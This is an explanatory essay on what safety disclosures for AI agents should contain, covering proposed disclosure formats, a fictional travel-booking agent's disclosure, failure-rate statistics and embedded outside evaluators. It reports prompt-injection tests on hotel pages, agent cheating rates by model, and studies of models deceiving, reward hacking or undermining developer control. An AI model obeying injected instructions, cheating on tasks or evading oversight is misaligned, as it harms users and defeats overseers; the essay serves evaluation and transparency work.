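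Illinois's audits may help with this, but a company with a vague framework could pass easily, because the auditor checks whether it has followed the law and its own framework.

Developers such as OpenAI also warn that detailed reports could help attackers. The state laws address this risk by letting developers remove sensitive passages and by keeping incident reports confidential. This secrecy protects users from copycat attacks, but unless officials pass on a warning, it also keeps the information from other companies that could have used it to defend themselves.

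The objection that rules age quickly is the hardest to answer, and the current laws are already showing their age. Only a handful of models so far were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a law written for a few exceptional models could soon cover many ordinary ones. More efficient training could also let a developer build a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. Newsom made a similar criticism when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later signed a law with the same training threshold.

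Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents at all. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting people use it in. They also want reporting to cover every company involved in deploying an agent, because the developer of a freely downloadable model can't see what happens to it after release.

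These criteria fit the dangers of agents much better than a count of operations does, but they would be harder to enforce. A regulator can check a developer's computing records, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how autonomous an agent is, as the Index's undecided rating of Comet shows.

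## What should a safety disclosure for an agent contain?

A customer can learn from a good safety disclosure what an agent can do, when a person can stop it, which tests it was given, how often it failed them, and which changes would make those results out of date. For a simple product, this information fits on a page or two. Staufer and colleagues ask developers to fill three gaps they found while compiling the Index: agent-specific system cards, documentation of sandboxing, and policies on how agents behave on the web.

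These are sensible headings, but a company can write something under each of them without giving any evidence. For HubSpot's penetration test, for example, the 2025 AI Agent Index found the tester's name but no results. HubSpot also uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, to protect the model behind its Breeze agents. A customer can't tell from the name how many harmful requests the tools stop, or how many harmless ones they block by mistake.

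### Four proposed formats

Several papers propose more detailed formats. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) describes the "agent cards" that people who oversee AI in large companies want. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the parts lists that software companies use to track security flaws. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks make a testable claim about each agent they use. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the tests themselves, including who ran them.

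| Format | What it records | Main readers | Trial so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Owner, tools, connected agents, autonomy, and evidence that the agent has only the access it needs | Executives and security staff in companies with many agents | None, only a prototype |
| AgentRiskBOM | What the agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and what it logs | Security reviewers and incident investigators | Records for 13 open-source agents |
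| Agent Reliability Profile | Operating limits, pass-or-fail results, the source of each entry, and the changes that void the result | Banks, their business partners and regulators | None |
| Audit card | Who tested what, how, with what access and for whose money | Anyone who reads a test report | Scores for 20 published reports |

Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI. They interviewed 10 practitioners and used a survey of 370 executives. One interviewee in healthcare described an employee with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access. The agent runs with its creator's access, so the colleague can get the records by asking it. A card listing the agent's permissions could reveal the problem before anyone shared the agent. In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocking of agents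 that break company policy as critical or highly critical. So executives want such controls, but nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent mistakes.

A traditional software parts list might show that a booking agent contains a browser component, but not that the agent can pay without asking. AgentRiskBOM adds that kind of information. Dutta and Moharir filled in records for 13 agents and then made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software found and correctly labelled all 33, but this was an easy test because every change was to a field that the software compares. It would miss a new tool that a developer forgot to record.

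Their scores for record-keeping are more informative. These measure, from 0 to 100, how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from an agent's logs and other records. Programming agents averaged 34.6, and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0. The researchers chose the scale themselves, so the exact numbers matter less than the missing logs. They also calculated an overall risk score in two ways, which gave an agent the same risk label only 46% of the time. A single risk grade in a disclosure therefore depends heavily on the method used to calculate it.

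Agent Reliability Profiles come closest to what a customer needs. Mike Hsu, the lead author, formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks. In a profile, a bank claims that its agent works reliably for a stated purpose, level of autonomy, and set of actions and controls. One of the paper's examples is an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. It may read case files and recommend a decision, but may not close a case or contact a customer. The profile lasts for one month, or until the model, tools, controls or types of crime covered change materially.

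Hsu and colleagues also have a good answer to headings without evidence. Each entry carries a label that gives its source (a test, the agent's actual settings, a document or a named person's word) or marks the information as missing. The claim "A person approves every payment" is much weaker if it comes from a policy document than if someone has checked the approval logs. If the logs show that staff approve everything without reading it, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Some conditions are strict minimums, so a single invented fact in a report on a money-laundering alert would block the profile, however good the agent's average score. The proposal is still a working draft from September 2026, and no bank has reported a trial.

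Before the Index, Staufer, Anka Reuel and colleagues scored 20 test reports on leading AI systems, giving each of nine topics 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the testers had evaluated (1.25), but poorly on what access the testers had (0.35) and on how the company had chosen and paid them (0.15). Seventeen reports contained nothing on the last topic. The researchers scored openness rather than the quality of the tests, so a report could earn full marks by explaining that nobody had reviewed its methods.

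Research papers on healthcare agents tend to report evaluation more completely than governance and safety. Li and Tao (2026), in *AGENT-O*, used a language model to check how completely 279 papers described such agents. Reporting on governance and safety, which includes human review and what happens when the agent fails, was incomplete in 82.8% of the papers scored on it. For evaluation, the figure was 25.8%. Enterprise developers in the Index tend to do the reverse, describing their controls but leaving out test results. A hospital would need both, because a test result is hard to use without knowing who was supposed to catch the agent's mistakes.

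### A disclosure for a travel-booking agent

The following disclosure is for TripAgent 2.0, a fictional agent that books flights and hotels with a stored payment card. It combines ideas from the four formats, and all the numbers are made up.

| Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Version and purpose | TripAgent 2.0, released on 2 November 2026, running on one fixed version of its model. For personal trips. We have not tested it for group or business travel. |
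| Tools | A web browser on our servers, the user's calendar, one payment card, and messages to the user. Users can't add other tools. |
| Permissions | The agent can read the calendar and add entries, but can't delete any. It can spend up to €500 per booking and €1,000 a month. The payment service enforces both limits, and the model never receives the card number. |
| Approval points | The user approves every payment and cancellation after seeing the seller, place, dates, total price and refund terms. If the user doesn't reply within 30 minutes, the agent stops. |
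| Stop control | A button in the app blocks all further actions. It worked within two seconds in 100 of 100 tests. It can't recall a payment already sent. |
| Conduct on the web | The agent signs its requests and leaves any site that refuses it. |
| Test: payments without approval | None in 300 bookings. |
| Test: booking errors | In 10 of 500 ordinary bookings (2%), the approval screen showed the wrong place, date or price. |
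| Test: users' attention | We put a deliberate error on the approval screen for 100 users, and 38 approved the booking anyway. |
| Test: prompt injection | We hid a different instruction on each of 400 hotel pages. With all the product's defences on, the agent obeyed 12 of them (3%). |
| Test: outside attackers | A security firm that we chose and paid attacked the complete product for 80 hours. It found three attacks that worked repeatedly. We have fixed two. The third can make the agent reveal the user's travel dates to a website. We will publish the details once we have fixed it, and by 15 January 2027 at the latest. |
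| Known incidents | In June 2026, four users approved hotels in Lisbon, Ohio, instead of Lisbon, Portugal. We refunded them and added the country to the approval screen. In August, a researcher showed that a hotel review could make the agent choose a more expensive room. We fixed this in nine days and know of no affected users. |
| Expiry | 1 February 2027, or earlier if we change the model, add a tool, raise a spending limit or remove an approval step. |

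A customer can combine these entries to estimate how many bookings will be wrong. If 2% of bookings reach the approval screen with an error and users miss 38% of errors, about 0.8% of bookings, or one in 130, will be wrong. The estimate is rough because real errors may be harder to spot than those planted in the study, and participants may read more carefully than they would at home. It is still far more useful than knowing only that the agent asks for approval.

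The customer can also use the answer to decide whether to accept the risks. Someone booking a weekend away might accept them and check the place name carefully, while a journalist meeting a confidential source might reject them because of the unfixed flaw involving travel dates.

Who enforces the spending limit also matters. If the limit were only an instruction to the model, a malicious web page might cause the agent to ignore it. The payment service enforces it, so the agent can't spend more than €500 on a booking even if an attacker controls the model, as long as the service works.

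### The same disclosure without the evidence

The company could also have described the same product like this.

| Entry | Weak version | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | "Connects securely to the services you travel with." | The agent reads the user's calendar. |
| Permissions | "Industry-standard encryption protects your payments." | How much the agent can spend, and what enforces the limit. |
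| Approval points | "You're always in control." | Whether the agent asks before paying, what the user sees, and what happens if nobody replies. |
| Stop control | "Cancel at any time." | Whether this means the task, the booking or the subscription, and that the user can't recall a payment. |
| Tests | "Tested by independent experts. Resists 97% of attacks." | The 97% comes from the company's own test. The experts found three attacks that worked repeatedly, and one still does. |
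| Known incidents | "No known breaches of customer data." | Four people booked hotels on the wrong continent, and a hotel review could make the agent choose a more expensive room. |

The weak version is hard to challenge because nothing in it is strictly false, and it would look almost as good as the full version to anyone counting filled entries. The entry on tests is the most misleading because it puts the experts' name next to a score they didn't produce. To guard against this, a reader can ask who ran each test and whether the result covers the whole product. OpenAI's prompt-injection scores for ChatGPT Agent, for example, covered only part of the product.

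### How to judge a reported failure rate

A test with no failures doesn't show that an agent never fails. If an agent fails 3% of the time, the chance that it succeeds in all of 100 independent trials is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Someone who sees no failures in 100 trials can therefore rule out a true failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 1% or 2%.

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. TripAgent made 300 bookings without an unapproved payment, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 10,000 bookings a month, that could mean up to 100 unapproved payments. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A safer design would have the payment service refuse any payment without an approval code from the user's app, and the company could then test that one rule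 thoroughly.

Rates above zero are uncertain as well. Twelve failures in 400 trials give a rate of 3%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. Small differences between products may therefore be due to chance. If one agent fails once in 100 trials and another fails three times, those results don't show that the first is safer.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The company could have reported 100 trials after testing 10 hotel pages 10 times each. But if the agent always reacted to the same page in the same way, those would amount to only 10 trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 26% even if no failures occurred. A good disclosure therefore gives the number of different cases as well as the number of runs. Hsu and colleagues want testers to repeat runs because agents can respond differently to the same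 task, but they do not say how many repeats are enough.

The statistics are even less useful against attackers who adapt. TripAgent followed 12 of the 400 hidden instructions. An attacker who found one of those 12 could put it on every page they controlled, and might then succeed almost every time.

For this reason, a customer can learn from the 80 hours of outside attacks, but not from the 3%, that skilled people can get through and roughly how much work it takes. If the firm had found no way through, the customer would know only that this team had failed in the time it had. How reassuring that was would depend on the number of hours, the attackers' access and the defences in place.

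A failure rate also doesn't show how much harm a failure does. An agent that picks a room without breakfast in 5% of bookings may be more acceptable than one that sends a passport scan to a stranger in 0.1%. A single overall rate would hide this difference, so the company should report serious failures separately.

### Evidence from outsiders

Customers can reasonably trust outside testers more than a company's own staff, but only if the testers can see enough and publish what they find. Until recently, developers often gave outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its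 monitoring covers every place where it uses a model.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared the six to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

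OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Two of the groups have described their work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research said that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. The staff will look at training, tests and the models OpenAI uses internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

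Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that information, readers can't interpret a favourable report. For example, if assessors found no sign of sabotage but had seen only a tenth of the relevant records, the public would need to know both facts.

Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the new programme fell far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the programme and called the partners credible. He also thought the programme plausibly met OpenAI's separate commitments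 under the White House accord.

Money can compromise outside assessors too. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them. Such support creates a much weaker conflict of interest than a fee, but METR's work would be harder if a company withdrew that access. An audit card would record these arrangements so that readers could judge them.

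Embedded assessors study some of the most powerful models and their developers. They don't test Comet, Breeze or the thousands of agents that customers build on other platforms. A small company such as the maker of TripAgent is more likely to hire a security firm for a few weeks. The company could still copy the most important terms of embedded assessments by letting the firm publish its findings and describe the access it was given.

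Outsiders can also test products. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
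| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the two Google models is the most useful result for a customer, because it shows that a developer's reputation is a poor guide to a particular model and that a builder could make its agent much more or less honest by switching models. The differences near the top are less reliable. With only 25 scenarios, one or two that suit a model could account for a gap of three percentage points, however many times Gray Swan repeated them.

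The tracker also can't show how often a finished product such as TripAgent would cheat, since the product has its own instructions, tools and approval steps. Gray Swan has tested a model for Anthropic, one of the companies it ranks, though there is no sign that this affected the results.

### Why Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside assessors should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. She thinks most discussion of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims companies make about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants assessors to start by producing much more evidence.

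She expects three benefits if they publish it. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which they find hard to do privately because they are competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could join the debate about standards. The public could judge the assessors. If assessors published only their verdicts, a company could hire a friendly assessor and few people would notice.

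The last benefit applies equally to ordinary products. TripAgent's customers can't tell whether the security firm was any good, but other security researchers could if they had a list of the attacks it tried. Most customers will never read such a list, but they can still benefit if a journalist or a competitor reads it and points out what the firm missed.

Cotra's doubts about verification apply less to a product like TripAgent. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a very powerful model might try to escape human control, but a tester can check whether a booking agent has paid without approval. The narrow, testable claims that Hsu and colleagues propose therefore already make sense for such agents.

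Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible, because assessors have limited time and companies have secrets to protect. Her team described its methods publicly in the Hugging Face investigation, but did not publish its prompts or code.

### Objections from developers

**Security.** The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold the text of an attack, but not its success rate. It can also justify delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. As a compromise, TripAgent's disclosure warns customers what the unfixed flaw can expose, leaves out how the flaw works, and sets a date for publishing the rest. Without a date, a company could withhold the details for years by saying the repair is unfinished.

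Some details look harmless but could help attackers if made public. If an agent could spend up to €50 without approval, a thief who knew the limit could charge €49 to avoid needing approval. The company could instead show the limit to users in the app and let them lower it.

Companies may reasonably want to keep their instructions to the model secret, since these can take months to write. Dutta and Moharir suggest recording a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it. Without reading the instructions, a reviewer can then check whether they have changed since testing, but not whether they are any good.

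For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved what METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report. This process lets outsiders use confidential information as evidence, but it also gives companies a chance to remove embarrassing facts. A rule like the one in Illinois, which requires developers to explain what they redact, would make removing such facts harder.

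A developer already knows which tools its agent has, how much it can spend and when it asks for approval. Listing these is the easiest part of a disclosure and one of the most useful. Tests take more work, and it would be unreasonable to expect a five-person company to match OpenAI's. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels. At the first, a company only compiles its own documents and settings. At the second it runs tests, and at the third an outside assessor runs them. A company could reserve the third level for agents that can do serious harm.

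They also propose a profile for platforms such as HubSpot's, where customers build too many agents for anyone to test individually. The platform would publish this profile, which would set limits on what any agent built there can do. For example, it might guarantee that no agent can email people outside the business without approval. An assessor could test that guarantee once for every agent on the platform. But a flaw in the shared control would affect all those agents at once.

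An agent's developer may update it every few weeks, so a long report can quickly go out of date. Elsayed and Jones propose software that fills in agent cards from an agent's current settings and adds new test results as they arrive. This would work well for tools and permissions, but TripAgent's maker would still have to hire the security firm again after a major change.

Not every change needs a full set of new tests. If TripAgent's maker lowered the spending limit, its earlier results on prompt injection would probably still hold. If the company switched to a new model, it should repeat all the tests that depend on the model, even if the new model had better scores. Most changes fall between these two, and Hsu and colleagues list which ones require full retesting as an open question. Until that is settled, the company should at least print the tested version next to every result, so customers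 can check whether it is the version they are about to give their payment card to.
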